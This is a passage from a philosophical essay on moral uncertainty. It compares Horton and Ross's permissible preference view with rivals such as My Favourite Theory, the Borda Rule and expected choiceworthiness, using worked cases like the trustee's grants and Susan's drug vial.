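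Bales offers two replacements for the simple answers and doesn't choose between them. Under his Modest principle, definitely permissible options are acceptable, definitely impermissible ones are not, and an indeterminately permissible option is acceptable unless an alternative dominates it in the way that Wealth dominates Pittance. Under Cardinal Hedging, the agent should add up each option's values on all the sharpenings and choose the option with the highest total.

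Modest and Cardinal Hedging disagree about compromises. Suppose one option ranks second of three on both sharpenings, while each of the others ranks best on one and worst on the other. Modest rejects the compromise because it is impermissible on both sharpenings. Cardinal Hedging recommends it if its values are high enough, much as a cautious person under ordinary uncertainty may choose an option she knows is not the best. On the permissible preference view, the answer depends on whether utility functions between the two sharpenings are permissible, as it did for the river.

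Bales shows that permitting every undominated option would permit some bad compromises. Bertha cares only about herself and will enter the cabinet next week. She can arrange for After-Bertha to get $1,000, take $100 now, or split the money so that she gets $50.01 now and After-Bertha gets $50.01 later. If After-Bertha is Bertha, the split gives her $100.02, two cents more than taking $100 now. If not, it gives her about $50 less. Neither alternative dominates the split, but it is a poor bargain. The permissible preference view rejects it at every weight. If p is the weight on the two being the same person, the split beats taking $100 only when p is above about 0.9996, and at those weights paying After-Bertha is worth nearly $1,000.

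Cardinal Hedging also rules out the split, with totals of $1,000 for paying After-Bertha, $200 for taking the money now and $150.03 for the split. But it fails when sharpenings have no common unit, because its verdict can then depend on the unit used. Suppose the donor is certain of the pluralist theory, and her two extreme rates are 2 and 5 hours of classes per night of shelter. Measured in nights, the classes total 15 + 6 = 21 and the shelter totals 20, so she should fund the classes. Measured in hours, the classes total 60 and the shelter totals 20 + 50 = 70, so she should fund the shelter. The permissible preference view permits either gift, whichever unit she uses.

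### Permissible or indeterminately permissible?

When an option is best on only one way of settling an indeterminacy, its permissibility depends on whether the indeterminacy is in the values or in the standard for preferences. If the standard clearly permits preferences that match this way of settling it, the option is definitely permissible, because Horton and Ross's rule requires only that *some* permissible preferences rank it first. So it is definitely permissible for the donor who is certain of the pluralist theory to fund the classes.

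Someone who thinks the donor must make the better gift will describe her position differently. On each sharpening, only one gift is better and only that gift is permissible, so each gift is indeterminately permissible. Both are still acceptable under Modest, since neither dominates the other. The practical advice is the same here under either description, but only Horton and Ross's lets her say that she has definitely acted permissibly.

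Their rule can still produce indeterminate permissions if the standard is vague. Bales reports an example from Tom Dougherty in which a person may save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many. For some number in between, it is indeterminate whether she may save the friend. On the permissible preference view, it would be indeterminate whether she may care that much more about her friend than about strangers.

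Suppose that rates from 2 to 5 hours of classes per night are clearly permissible for the donor, and that rates from 1.5 to 2 are borderline. If her credence in the relief theory is 0.4, the classes have an expected utility of 0.6 × 30/r = 18/r, which exceeds the shelter's only at rates below 1.8. All of those rates are borderline or clearly impermissible, so it is indeterminate whether she may fund the classes. Funding the shelter is definitely permissible, so she should do that. Bales's counterexample does not refute Liberal's advice to choose a definitely permissible option when there is one, because no option in the counterexample was definitely permissible.

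## Keeping a series of choices consistent

The permissible preference view applies to each choice separately. A person who faces several choices can therefore act on one set of permissible preferences today and another tomorrow, and lose something that is valuable according to both sets.

Suppose the trustee has provisionally given her grant to the improved wetland project, which is worth 11 on the nature theory and 1 on the human theory. She has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, and every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on the nature theory is permissible. In March she can move the grant to the clinic, but the improved wetland project will then lapse. In June she can move it again, to the original wetland project. The expected utilities at the two extreme weights are:

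| Weight on the nature theory | Improved wetland | Clinic | Original wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

In March she moves the grant from the improved wetland to the clinic, because the clinic is better at a weight of 0.3. In June she moves it from the clinic to the original wetland, because the original wetland is better at a weight of 0.7. Both moves are permissible, yet she ends up with the original wetland when she could have kept the improved one, whose expected utility is 0.5 higher at every weight.

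No single set of preferences supports both moves. Here A-plus is the improved item, A is the plain version, B is the alternative, and u is any utility function that ranks A-plus above A.

1. Swapping A-plus for B is best relative to u only if u(B) is at least u(A-plus).
2. Swapping B for A is best relative to u only if u(A) is at least u(B).
3. If both swaps are best, u(A) is therefore at least u(A-plus), which contradicts the assumption that u ranks A-plus above A.

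In the trustee's case, the March move is best at weights up to 0.45 and the June move at weights of 0.5 or more.

Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. As Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the usual victim has cyclic preferences. None of the trustee's permissible preferences is cyclic, but switching between them has the same effect. She could even permissibly pay a small fee for each further move between the clinic and the original wetland, because each option is 2 units better than the other at one of the two weights.

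Foresight gives her some protection. If she is certain in March that she will move the grant again in June, giving up the improved wetland means getting the original one, which is not best at any weight, so the rule forbids the March move. But if she thinks she is only 50 per cent likely to move the grant again, the March move is permissible, because at a weight of 0.3 giving up the improved wetland has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.5, compared with 2 for keeping it.

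### Four responses

Requiring the trustee to keep one set of preferences throughout would prevent the loss if her credences stay the same, as the proof shows. Gustafsson goes further and uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences, which would leave the trustee with a single ranking to follow.

This requirement is harder to justify for moral permissibility, which doesn't depend on the chooser's preferences. Suppose one trustee moves the grant in March and retires, and her successor moves it again in June. The wetland loses as much as if one trustee had made both moves, but neither trustee has switched preferences. It would be strange if the June move were morally wrong only when the same person had made the March move.

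The requirement also has to allow for an honest change of mind. Some changes of mind are only changes in credence, and these pose no problem. Suppose the trustee keeps a weight of 0.4, at which the improved wetland has an expected utility of 2.5 and the clinic 3. After she moves the grant to the clinic, new arguments raise her credence in the nature theory to 0.8. The original wetland now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 × 0.4 = 3.2, and the clinic only 0.2 × 10 × 0.6 = 1.2. She should move the grant back. She was unlucky, but she has followed one utility function throughout.

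A change in what she cares about is harder to handle. Suppose she spends April at the marsh and her weight on the nature theory rises from 0.3 to 0.7, with no change in her credences. If she must keep her old weight, she has to act on preferences she no longer has, although the new ones are just as permissible. If sincere changes are exempt, the loss can still happen, and the requirement applies only to people who switch without a change in what they care about. They may find it hard to tell which kind of switch they are making.

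Another response is to judge whole plans. Moving the grant twice has an expected utility of 5w, and never moving it has 5w + 0.5, so no permissible preferences favour moving it twice. Horton and Ross state their rule for options, and neither their abstract nor the talk summary that ANU published discusses series of choices. But if a plan counts as an option, their rule forbids moving the grant twice.

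*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* raises a problem for this response. In June, moving the grant completes a forbidden plan, but it is permissible when judged by itself. If neither judgement takes priority, the trustee has no overall answer about what to do. If the judgement of the single step takes priority, the judgement of the plan makes no difference to what she may do. If the judgement of the plan takes priority, an option that lapsed in March affects what she may do in June. She would also have a great many plans to consider, because every choice completes several series of different lengths, including the series of all her choices so far.

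The paper argues against the view that past choices limit later ones. Barring a trustee from taking the original wetland because they gave up the improved one would treat a sunk cost as a reason. A builder who has half finished a canal should ask what finishing it would now cost and achieve, and ignore what she has already spent. Likewise, staying with the clinic in June will not bring back the improved wetland.

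The same paper compares this trustee with a second one, who gave up an improved clinic for the original wetland and can now move her grant to the original clinic. For both to avoid a loss, the first trustee must choose the clinic over the wetland and the second must choose the wetland over the clinic, although they have the same options. According to the paper, each trustee may use her history to break the deadlock, as she might use a coin, but she does not have to.

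It concludes that we should accept the result, and that a person who makes the swaps is no less rational than one who doesn't. It compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so two rational players get 2 each when they could have had 3.

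The comparison is only partly convincing. Neither player can choose for the other, but the trustee in March can often predict what she will do in June, and can sometimes commit herself in advance. Her June move seems permissible once the improved project has lapsed. But if she knew in March that she would make that move, her mistake was giving up the improved project in March, because no permissible preferences supported that choice.

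### Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory

Rules that avoid comparing value across theories face a related problem. One such rule, My Favourite Theory, is that a person should follow the theory in which she has most credence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes a case in which people who follow this rule do worse in expectation by every theory they take seriously.

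A woman divides her credence evenly between two theories. She is about to read a new argument that supports one of them, and thinks it equally likely to support either. It will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + ε, where ε is more than 0 and less than 1/4. She will then choose between a risky option and a safe one, with values that depend on which theory the argument supports:

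| Argument supports | Option | Value on Theory 1 | Value on Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

In each situation, the theory she then finds more credible ranks the risky option first, so My Favourite Theory tells her to take it.

Now consider her two plans before she reads the argument. The probability that Theory 1 is true and the argument supports it is 1/2 × (1/2 + ε). Dividing this by her credence of 1/2 in Theory 1 gives the probability that the argument supports Theory 1 if Theory 1 is true, which is 1/2 + ε. On Theory 1, the expected value of always taking the risky option is therefore

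(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

and the expected value of always taking the safe option is 4. Since ε is less than 1/4, the safe plan is better. If ε is 0.1, for example, the risky plan is worth only 3.4. The calculation for Theory 2 is the same, so she knows in advance that the plan she will follow is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. Each calculation uses the values of one theory only, so the argument needs no exchange rate.

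Several other rules recommend the risky option in both situations:

- My Favourite Option chooses whatever is most likely to be right. When ε is 0.1, that is the risky option, with a probability of 0.6.
- The Borda Rule gives an option a point for each alternative it beats on a theory, subtracts a point for each alternative that beats it, and weights the scores by credence. The risky option scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the safe one scores −0.2.
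- Lockhart's equal-range method gives the risky option a score of 0.6 and the safe one 0.4.
- Variance normalisation gives every theory the same spread of values, which amounts to the same thing when there are only two options.

The new argument also determines which options she gets, which may seem contrived. Gustafsson removes this feature in a second case, where a separate chance event decides which theory favours the risky option. That option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 6 on both. My Favourite Theory now recommends the risky option only when the more credible theory favours it. This plan has an expected value of 5 + 3ε on each theory, which is still less than the safe option's 6 if ε is below 1/3.

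A defender of these rules could say that the woman should choose a plan at the start and stick to it, which is called resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that she would then be ignoring the new moral argument, which hardly seems conscientious, and that there is no reason why her opinions at one moment should govern all her later choices. The Borda Rule and Lockhart's method also avoid the bad plan if she uses them to compare whole plans from the start, but her choice in one situation then depends on options that she can no longer reach.

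### The permissible preference view in the same case

Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that the woman gives Theory 1 a weight of w and Theory 2 a weight of 1 − w. If the argument supports Theory 1, her options have these expected utilities:

- Risky: 0.6 × 5w + 0.4 × 1(1 − w) = 2.6w + 0.4
- Safe: 0.6 × 4w + 0.4 × 4(1 − w) = 0.8w + 1.6

If the argument supports Theory 1, the risky option is best when w is at least 2/3. By symmetry, if the argument supports Theory 2, the risky option is best when w is at most 1/3. No weight meets both conditions, so a person who keeps one weight never follows the plan of taking the risky option whichever theory the argument supports.

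She may still take one of the risks. At a weight of 0.7, she takes the risky option if the argument supports Theory 1 and the safe option otherwise. On Theory 1, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, which is better than the 4 she would get by always taking the safe option. On Theory 2, it has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, which is worse than 4. She favours Theory 1 over Theory 2, but she doesn't do worse on both.

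The result holds for any number of theories. If a person's utility function gives theory i a positive weight wᵢ, then a plan's expected utility at the start is

the sum, over every theory i, of P(Tᵢ) × wᵢ × Eᵢ(plan)

where Eᵢ(plan) is the plan's expected value if theory i is true. If she updates her credences on what she learns and maximises expected utility at each step, her plan also has the highest total at the start, because she has made the best choice for each thing she might learn. Another plan that was better on every theory would have a higher total, which is impossible. The same goes for a plan that was better on some theories and no worse on the rest. This last point depends on every weight being positive, since a theory with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the total.

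A person who switches weights has no such guarantee. If weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are permissible, she may take the risky option in both situations, using a weight of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. She then follows a plan worth 3.4 on both theories instead of the one worth 4. If only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible, she must take the safe option both times, so a narrow enough range prevents the problem in this case even if she switches.

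The calculation also helps explain why Lockhart's method fails. When the argument supports Theory 1, the options differ by 1 unit on Theory 1 and by 3 on Theory 2, so equal ranges require a weight of 0.75 on Theory 1. When the argument supports Theory 2, that weight must be 0.25. A person who follows the method therefore switches exchange rates without meaning to.

Gustafsson makes a similar point about maximising expected choiceworthiness. He suspects that any exchange rate between theories is arbitrary, but notes that even an arbitrary rate prevents these losses if a person keeps to it. This fits the permissible preference view quite well, since anyone who keeps to one permissible rate avoids the losses, whether or not that rate is correct.

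### How much consistency rationality demands

Keeping one utility function is sufficient to avoid these losses, but rationality might require less. In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed proposes a weaker test. For any series of decisions T, let C\*(T) be the set of outcomes a person might reach by choosing in her usual way at each step, and let C(T\*) be the set she would be willing to pick in a direct choice among all the outcomes T makes possible. Her way of choosing is rational if and only if, for every series, C\*(T) is a subset of C(T\*), meaning that she would be willing to pick directly any outcome she might reach.

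Ahmed's example of a failure is a guest who wants exactly one glass of wine when she can choose among none, one and two, but who takes the larger amount whenever she has only two options. At a party, she can refuse wine altogether or accept a first glass and then decide about a second. If she accepts the first, she will take the second too, so she ends up with none or two instead of the one she wanted. If she foresees this, she will welcome a host who limits her to one. Ahmed thinks the test has authority because anyone who fails it can see that she is frustrating her own aims.

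A trustee who is willing to take any permissible option at each step also fails. In a direct choice, she would accept the improved wetland or the clinic but never the original wetland, yet the two swaps could leave her with the original wetland. She can avoid this by following Ahmed's approach, on which she should keep the improved wetland in March if she knows that she would be willing to make the June swap. This is stricter than the expected utility calculation, which allowed her to accept a 50 per cent chance of swapping back.

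The river project, worth 4 on both theories, is a harder case. Suppose the trustee must first choose a shortlist, either the wetland and the river or the river and the clinic, and then fund a project from it. The river is permissible on both shortlists but impermissible when all three projects are available. If she is willing to take any permissible option from her shortlist, she might end up with the river whichever shortlist she chooses. Ahmed proves that a person can pass his test only if her choices among outcomes satisfy union consistency, which the permissible preference view violates here.

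That violation matters in a series of choices, even though it seemed harmless in a single one. The trustee needs a further restraint on how she uses her permissions, and keeping the same weight throughout provides it. At a weight of 0.3, for example, she picks the shortlist with the clinic and then funds the clinic.

She doesn't always need that much restraint. Suppose she awards one grant this year and another next year, choosing between the wetland and the clinic each time, and the values of the two grants add up. If she funds the wetland using a weight of 0.7 and then the clinic using a weight of 0.3, she has switched preferences. But if she had chosen among all the pairs of grants at once, funding one of each would have tied for best at a weight of 0.5. She has therefore reached an outcome she could have accepted from the start, and by Ahmed's test she has no reason to regret the switch.

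The test is also more lenient than expected utility theory about preferences. Ahmed describes someone who would accept one unit of pain for $2, and a second unit for another $2, but would rather have no pain and no money than two units of pain and $4. Her preferences are cyclic, so Horton and Ross's rule cannot use them. But she can pass Ahmed's test if, in a direct choice among all three outcomes, she would accept either of the painful ones. When Ahmed extends the test to uncertain outcomes, the extended test does require something close to the sure-thing principle, which he finds odd given that it doesn't require transitivity.

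Ahmed's discussion of Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays bears on honest changes of mind. Suppose the man expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday afternoon and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he agrees to 1.2 more on Tuesday in return for 1 less on Wednesday, leaving him with 6.2 and 4. On Tuesday morning he starts to care about that day's pain and accepts an offer to move 1.1 units to Wednesday. He now faces 5.1 on each day, worse than the original 5. Ahmed argues that this shows at most that the two attitudes combine badly, not that either is irrational. A man who cared nothing about Tuesdays even when they arrived would not lose out. The same is true of the trustee who came back from the marsh with a new weight, since her old preferences and her new ones each pass the test when she keeps to them.

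## Choosing between this rule and its rivals

Keeping to one exchange rate protects a person from losing out over a series of choices, but so does maximising expected choiceworthiness. Anyone who prefers the permissible preference view therefore needs other reasons, and the quickest way to find them is to apply all the rules to one case.

MacAskill and Ord describe a suitable case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive with a disability and a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she will recover completely and have a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, both will survive with a welfare of 49. Susan is certain that she should add up welfare, but she doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's or not at all. MacAskill and Ord make the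 two theories equally likely. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 will avoid some ties:

| Option | Human-only theory (0.6) | Equal theory (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| Treat Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug isn't best on either theory, so Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong. MacAskill and Ord still think she should do it, because each alternative risks a grave wrong. Philosophers call such cases Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson, who described a doctor choosing between three drugs. One would partly cure her patient. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and one would kill, but she couldn't tell which was which.

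### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The expected choiceworthiness of splitting the drug is 0.6 × 49 + 0.4 × 98 = 68.6, compared with 50 for treating Anne and 40 for treating Charlotte, so Susan must split it.

MacAskill and Ord's main argument for the rule is that expected utility theory is the standard way to deal with uncertainty, whether the uncertainty is about biology, history or truths that could not have been otherwise. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. Mathematics fixes the digit, but a person who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for the bet. Moral truths may also be necessary, but that is no reason to treat uncertainty about them differently. MacAskill and Ord don't insist on expected utility theory, and if a theory that gives extra weight to risk is right for factual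 uncertainty, they would use it for moral uncertainty too.

This is a good argument for treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but Horton and Ross also do that. Under ordinary uncertainty, expected utility theory takes its utilities from a person's preferences, so the two travellers could rank Bangkok and the lottery differently without either making a mistake. The analogy supports a single ranking for everyone only if the theories leave people no freedom in how much to care about what is at stake. That assumption is most plausible where comparisons are easy, as in Susan's case, where both theories give Anne's welfare the same value and this provides an obvious exchange rate between them.

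### Riedener's axioms

In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) defends the same kind of rule for uncertainty about axiologies (theories of moral value). He calls an option "m-better" if it is better once we take into account uncertainty about axiologies as well as facts. He begins by asking what the rule means. In his example, someone says that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte. We don't know what she means by the number until she explains it. She might mean that saving ten people like Edward is as good as saving thirty-seven people like Charlotte.

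Riedener's argument requires rankings of prospects to be "vNM-conformable", meaning they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It also uses the Pareto Condition, which connects the m-value ranking to the axiologies. If two prospects are equally good on every axiology, they are equally m-good, and if one is at least as good on all of them and better on some, it is m-better. John Harsanyi had used similar conditions, with people in place of axiologies, to argue for a form of utilitarianism.

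Susan's two theories illustrate why such conditions lead to a weighted sum:

1. By the Pareto Condition, the overall utility of an option depends only on its value h on the human-only theory and its value e on the equal theory. Call this utility U(h, e).
2. Suppose a prospect has a probability q of yielding the values (h, e) and otherwise yields (0, 0). If each theory ranks prospects by expected value, both theories rank it level with a sure option worth (qh, qe).
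3. By the Pareto Condition, the prospect and the sure option are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking also meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, U(qh, qe) = q × U(h, e) + (1 − q) × U(0, 0).
4. The same reasoning works for a gamble between any two options. So U must be linear, which means that U(h, e) = a × h + b × e + a constant, and the Pareto Condition makes a and b positive.

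The weights a and b reflect both Susan's credences and the exchange rate between the theories. If the m-value ranking is complete, there is only one pair of weights, apart from the choice of unit. A defender of several permissible preferences would deny that the ranking must be complete. Similar reasoning can then yield a set of pairs, with one option better than another only if it has the higher sum for every pair. Riedener himself devotes a chapter to incomplete rankings.

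Rejecting completeness isn't enough to reach Horton and Ross's rule, because an incomplete ranking most naturally permits every unbeaten option, including compromises like the river. A defender of their rule could instead accept that each person's preferences should meet all of Riedener's conditions, but deny that everyone's must have the same weights. The conditions determine the form of U but not the values of a and b. On this reading, they support what Horton and Ross's rule shares with its rival, but leave open how many exchange rates are permissible.

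### Following the most credible theory or option

The philosopher Edward Gracely thought it was meaningless to weigh theories against each other. He was an early defender of My Favourite Theory, the rule that a person should follow the theory she finds most credible. The rule does not require comparing value across theories, and it prevents improbable theories with enormous stakes from determining the choice. But it requires Susan to treat Anne and let Charlotte die for one unit of Anne's welfare, although Susan thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Charlotte matters just as much.

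The simple version of the rule also gives odd results when theories are equally credible. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. In their 2014 defence of the rule, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman avoided this by adding that a person may not act on whichever of the tied theories she has violated most recently. Sabotaging the clinic violates the pro-choice view, so John may not punish himself on the basis of that view the next day. Gustafsson and Torpman also use a less credible theory to choose between options when the most credible one favours none of them.

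A deeper problem is how to count theories. Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory on which killing one person to save ten is wrong. My Favourite Theory permits her to kill. Then she learns that two slightly different forms of utilitarianism exist, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids killing, although her credence in it is still 0.4.

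Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as the same only if the person is certain that they will never disagree about a choice she faces. This leaves most people with a huge number of theories and very little credence in any of them. MacAskill and Ord give the example of Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of ninety-eight forms of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Under My Favourite Theory, she has to follow utilitarianism even when all ninety-eight alternatives, with a combined credence of 0.98, forbid what it recommends. Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory because of the losses it can cause over a series of choices.

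My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. Tracy would then follow the prioritarian theories. But the rule still tells Susan to treat Anne, since that is the best option with a probability of 0.6, and it can force people into harmful series of trades. MacAskill and Ord's Ursula has three theories:

| Option | Theory 1 (0.33) | Theory 2 (0.33) | Theory 3 (0.34) |
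|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A-minus | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If Ursula follows My Favourite Option and has A, she must trade it for B, which is better on Theories 2 and 3. She must then trade B for C, which is better on Theories 1 and 2, and C for A-minus, which is better on Theories 1 and 3. She ends up with something worse than A on every theory. The permissible preference view might allow each of these trades, if the permissible weights vary enough, but she could always avoid the loss by keeping to one set of preferences.

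### Voting and equal influence

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use different rules for theories that provide different amounts of information. They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where values are comparable. But calculating an expected value requires comparing the sizes of the gaps between options, which some theories don't seem to allow. On Kant's theory, for example, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems to make no sense to ask which gap is larger.

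For theories that only rank options, they propose borrowing from voting theory, because a person with credence in conflicting theories has to find a compromise, much like a group of people with conflicting preferences. They treat each theory as a voter, weight its vote in proportion to the person's credence in it, and add up the votes using the Borda Rule.

Suppose Susan's theories gave only rankings. Treating Anne beats two alternatives on the human-only theory and loses to two on the equal theory, so its Borda score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Splitting the drug beats one alternative and loses to one on both theories, so it scores 0. Treating Charlotte scores −0.4, so Susan should treat Anne. The facts that made splitting attractive don't exist if the theories only rank options, so it doesn't matter here that the Borda Rule ignores such facts.

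The rule can also stop a theory with infinite stakes from overriding all the others. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If the second theory counts lying as infinitely bad, the expected value of lying is minus infinity, and Doug must let the ten people die. If that theory only ranks his options, he should lie according to the Borda Rule.

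The Borda Rule's result can depend on how a person lists her options. Suppose Susan could also split the drug carelessly, which would leave both patients with a welfare of 48. This is worse than splitting it carefully on both theories, so it ought to be irrelevant. But treating Anne now scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, and splitting carefully scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, so under the Borda Rule Susan should now split the drug carefully instead of treating Anne. This violates contraction consistency, because removing careless splitting, which Susan would never choose, makes careful splitting impermissible. The permissible preference view always satisfies that condition.

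MacAskill uses a measure on the set of options so that dividing one option into several similar ones doesn't give it extra influence. Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural measure would keep the results from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. He also objects that the Borda Rule implicitly assigns amounts of value to theories that don't include any. He prefers a rule based on pairwise contests, which selects every option that no other option defeats in a particularly strong sense. In Susan's case, treating Anne wins both of its contests by 0.6 to 0.4, so this rule selects only that option.

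Normalisation rules are for theories that measure differences in value but don't share a scale. They are meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Lockhart's equal-range method is one example. In Susan's case, the distance between the best and worst options is already 50 on both theories, so the method gives the same verdict as maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead equalise the variance of the theories' values, which measures how widely the values spread around their average. This makes little difference if it is applied to Susan's three options alone, because the theories' standard deviations are about 23.3 and 23.1. But their proposal covers all possible options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there are infinitely many of these, so the variance depends on how much weight each one gets, and it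 isn't clear that any way of assigning the weights is better than all others.

Equal influence can also conflict with obvious comparisons. In choices that affect only animals, the equal theory's values vary while the human-only theory's stay at 0, so including these choices may well give the equal theory the larger variance. Normalising would then shrink its values, and Anne's life would count for less on the equal theory than on the human-only theory, although the theories agree about her. People who normalise only when they have no better way to compare theories avoid this problem. A defender of permissible preferences could accept each normalised scale as one reasonable exchange rate among several.

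### Dividing resources among theories

Some choices let a person divide resources among moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. On one theory she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and on another she should support local soup kitchens. A report for the Happier Lives Institute discusses giving each theory a share of a donor's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and spending that share as the theory recommends. If Jane has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, half her fortune goes to each cause.

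The proposal is attractive for donations. Jane needs to know only her credences and what each theory recommends. If her credence in a theory is 0.001, that theory determines how she donates only a thousandth of her money, however high its stakes are. But many choices, such as whether to keep a promise, involve nothing to divide.

Even for donations, dividing can waste money. Suppose each dollar spent on deworming does 10 units of good on the first theory and none on the second, and each dollar spent on soup kitchens does the reverse. A third charity does 9 units of good per dollar on both theories. If Jane gives half her money to deworming and half to soup kitchens, she does an average of 5 units of good per dollar on each theory. If she gives everything to the third charity, she does 9 on both. Two people who each controlled half the money and held different theories would agree to give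 it all to the third charity. This is one reason to replace simple division with bargaining, as the title of Kaczmarek and colleagues' article suggests.

The permissible preference view doesn't have this problem. If w is the weight on the first theory, deworming has an expected utility of 5w per dollar, the soup kitchens 5(1 − w) and the third charity 4.5. The third charity is best at every weight from 0.1 to 0.9. If the third charity isn't available, an equal division between the other two has an expected utility of 2.5, which ties for best at a weight of 0.5. So if that weight is permissible, Jane may divide her money equally between the two causes, but she doesn't have to.

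### Ignoring uncertainty about values

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that Susan's credences in the two theories affect what she ought to do, a position called externalism. She ought to treat Anne if the human-only theory is true and Charlotte if the equal theory is true. She should not split the drug in either case.

Their three arguments differ in force against the permissible preference view. Hedden argues that nobody can make the comparisons of value that rival rules need, but Horton and Ross's rule needs only limits on which exchange rates people may use, not a correct rate. Weatherson objects to caring about rightness as such, but someone with permissible preferences can care directly about Anne and Charlotte. Such a person wants Charlotte to live if chimpanzees' welfare matters, and needs no further desire to do what is right.

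Harman's argument is harder to answer. If a man is certain that some people don't matter, and permissibility depends on his credences, then his ignorance may make it permissible for him to mistreat them. Using the probabilities his evidence supports, instead of his credences, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if his evidence is badly misleading.

Defenders of maximising expected choiceworthiness often avoid Harman's objection by saying that their rule concerns rationality, not morality. MacAskill and Ord give this reply to Harman and Weatherson, whose arguments are about what a person morally ought to do. Horton and Ross can't rely on that reply, because they offer a moral version of their rule as well as a rational one.

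Weatherson also appeals to choices that affect only the chooser. Bob can visit an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, but he gives a little credence to the view that appreciating beauty is good for a person anyway. He would lose nothing by visiting, yet Weatherson thinks that Bob makes no mistake by walking past. MacAskill and Ord answer that it is hard to imagine Bob losing nothing by a dull visit, because he could spend the time on something he enjoys. They think that if he had two equally quick routes home and only one passed great buildings, he should take that one.

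They add a case that makes externalism look much less plausible. Rebecca is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can pursue one and give up the other, or take a middle path and miss only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. According to externalism, the middle path is a mistake whichever theory is true, but most people would surely advise her to take it.

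Another objection comes from Podgorski's case of Heloise, whose beliefs about facts depend on her beliefs about values. An externalist who counts only Heloise's factual uncertainty tells her to leave the box shut, although she is certain that opening it would be good. In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2022), Pamela Robinson replies that existing arguments of this kind are not decisive, and that externalists can also escape the stronger ones she identifies.

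An externalist might, for example, use the factual credences that Heloise has on the supposition of the true theory. Theory A is true, and on that supposition she is certain that the box holds an azzip, so she should open it. But suppose the angel tells her that a bridge is safe if Theory A is true and will collapse if Theory B is true. On the supposition of Theory A, the bridge is certainly safe, so this version of externalism lets her cross it to save a minute, even though she thinks she has an even chance of falling. This conflicts with the externalists' own view that people should avoid factual risks of this kind.

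### The verdicts side by side

A permissible utility function for Susan gives the human-only theory a weight of w and the equal theory a weight of 1 − w. Her options have these expected utilities:

- Treat Anne: 0.6 × 50w + 0.4 × 50(1 − w) = 20 + 10w
- Split the drug: 0.6 × 49w + 0.4 × 98(1 − w) = 39.2 − 9.8w
- Treat Charlotte: 0.4 × 100(1 − w) = 40 − 40w

Splitting the drug is best whenever the weight w is between about 0.03 and 0.97, so Susan must split it if the permissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.7. She must also split it if she maximises expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and Ord argue that a rule must be false if it recommends only options that are best on some theory. Horton and Ross's rule avoids this fault because one set of preferences can combine the concerns of several theories.

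Now suppose the drug works poorly in small doses, so splitting it leaves each patient with a welfare of 30. Splitting is then worth 30 on the human-only theory and 60 on the equal theory, and its expected choiceworthiness falls to 42. Its expected utility on the permissible preference view is 24 − 6w, which is never the highest of the options. Treating Charlotte is best when w is 0.4 or less, and treating Anne is best when w is 0.4 or more.

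| Rule | What it needs | Split leaves 49 each | Split leaves 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
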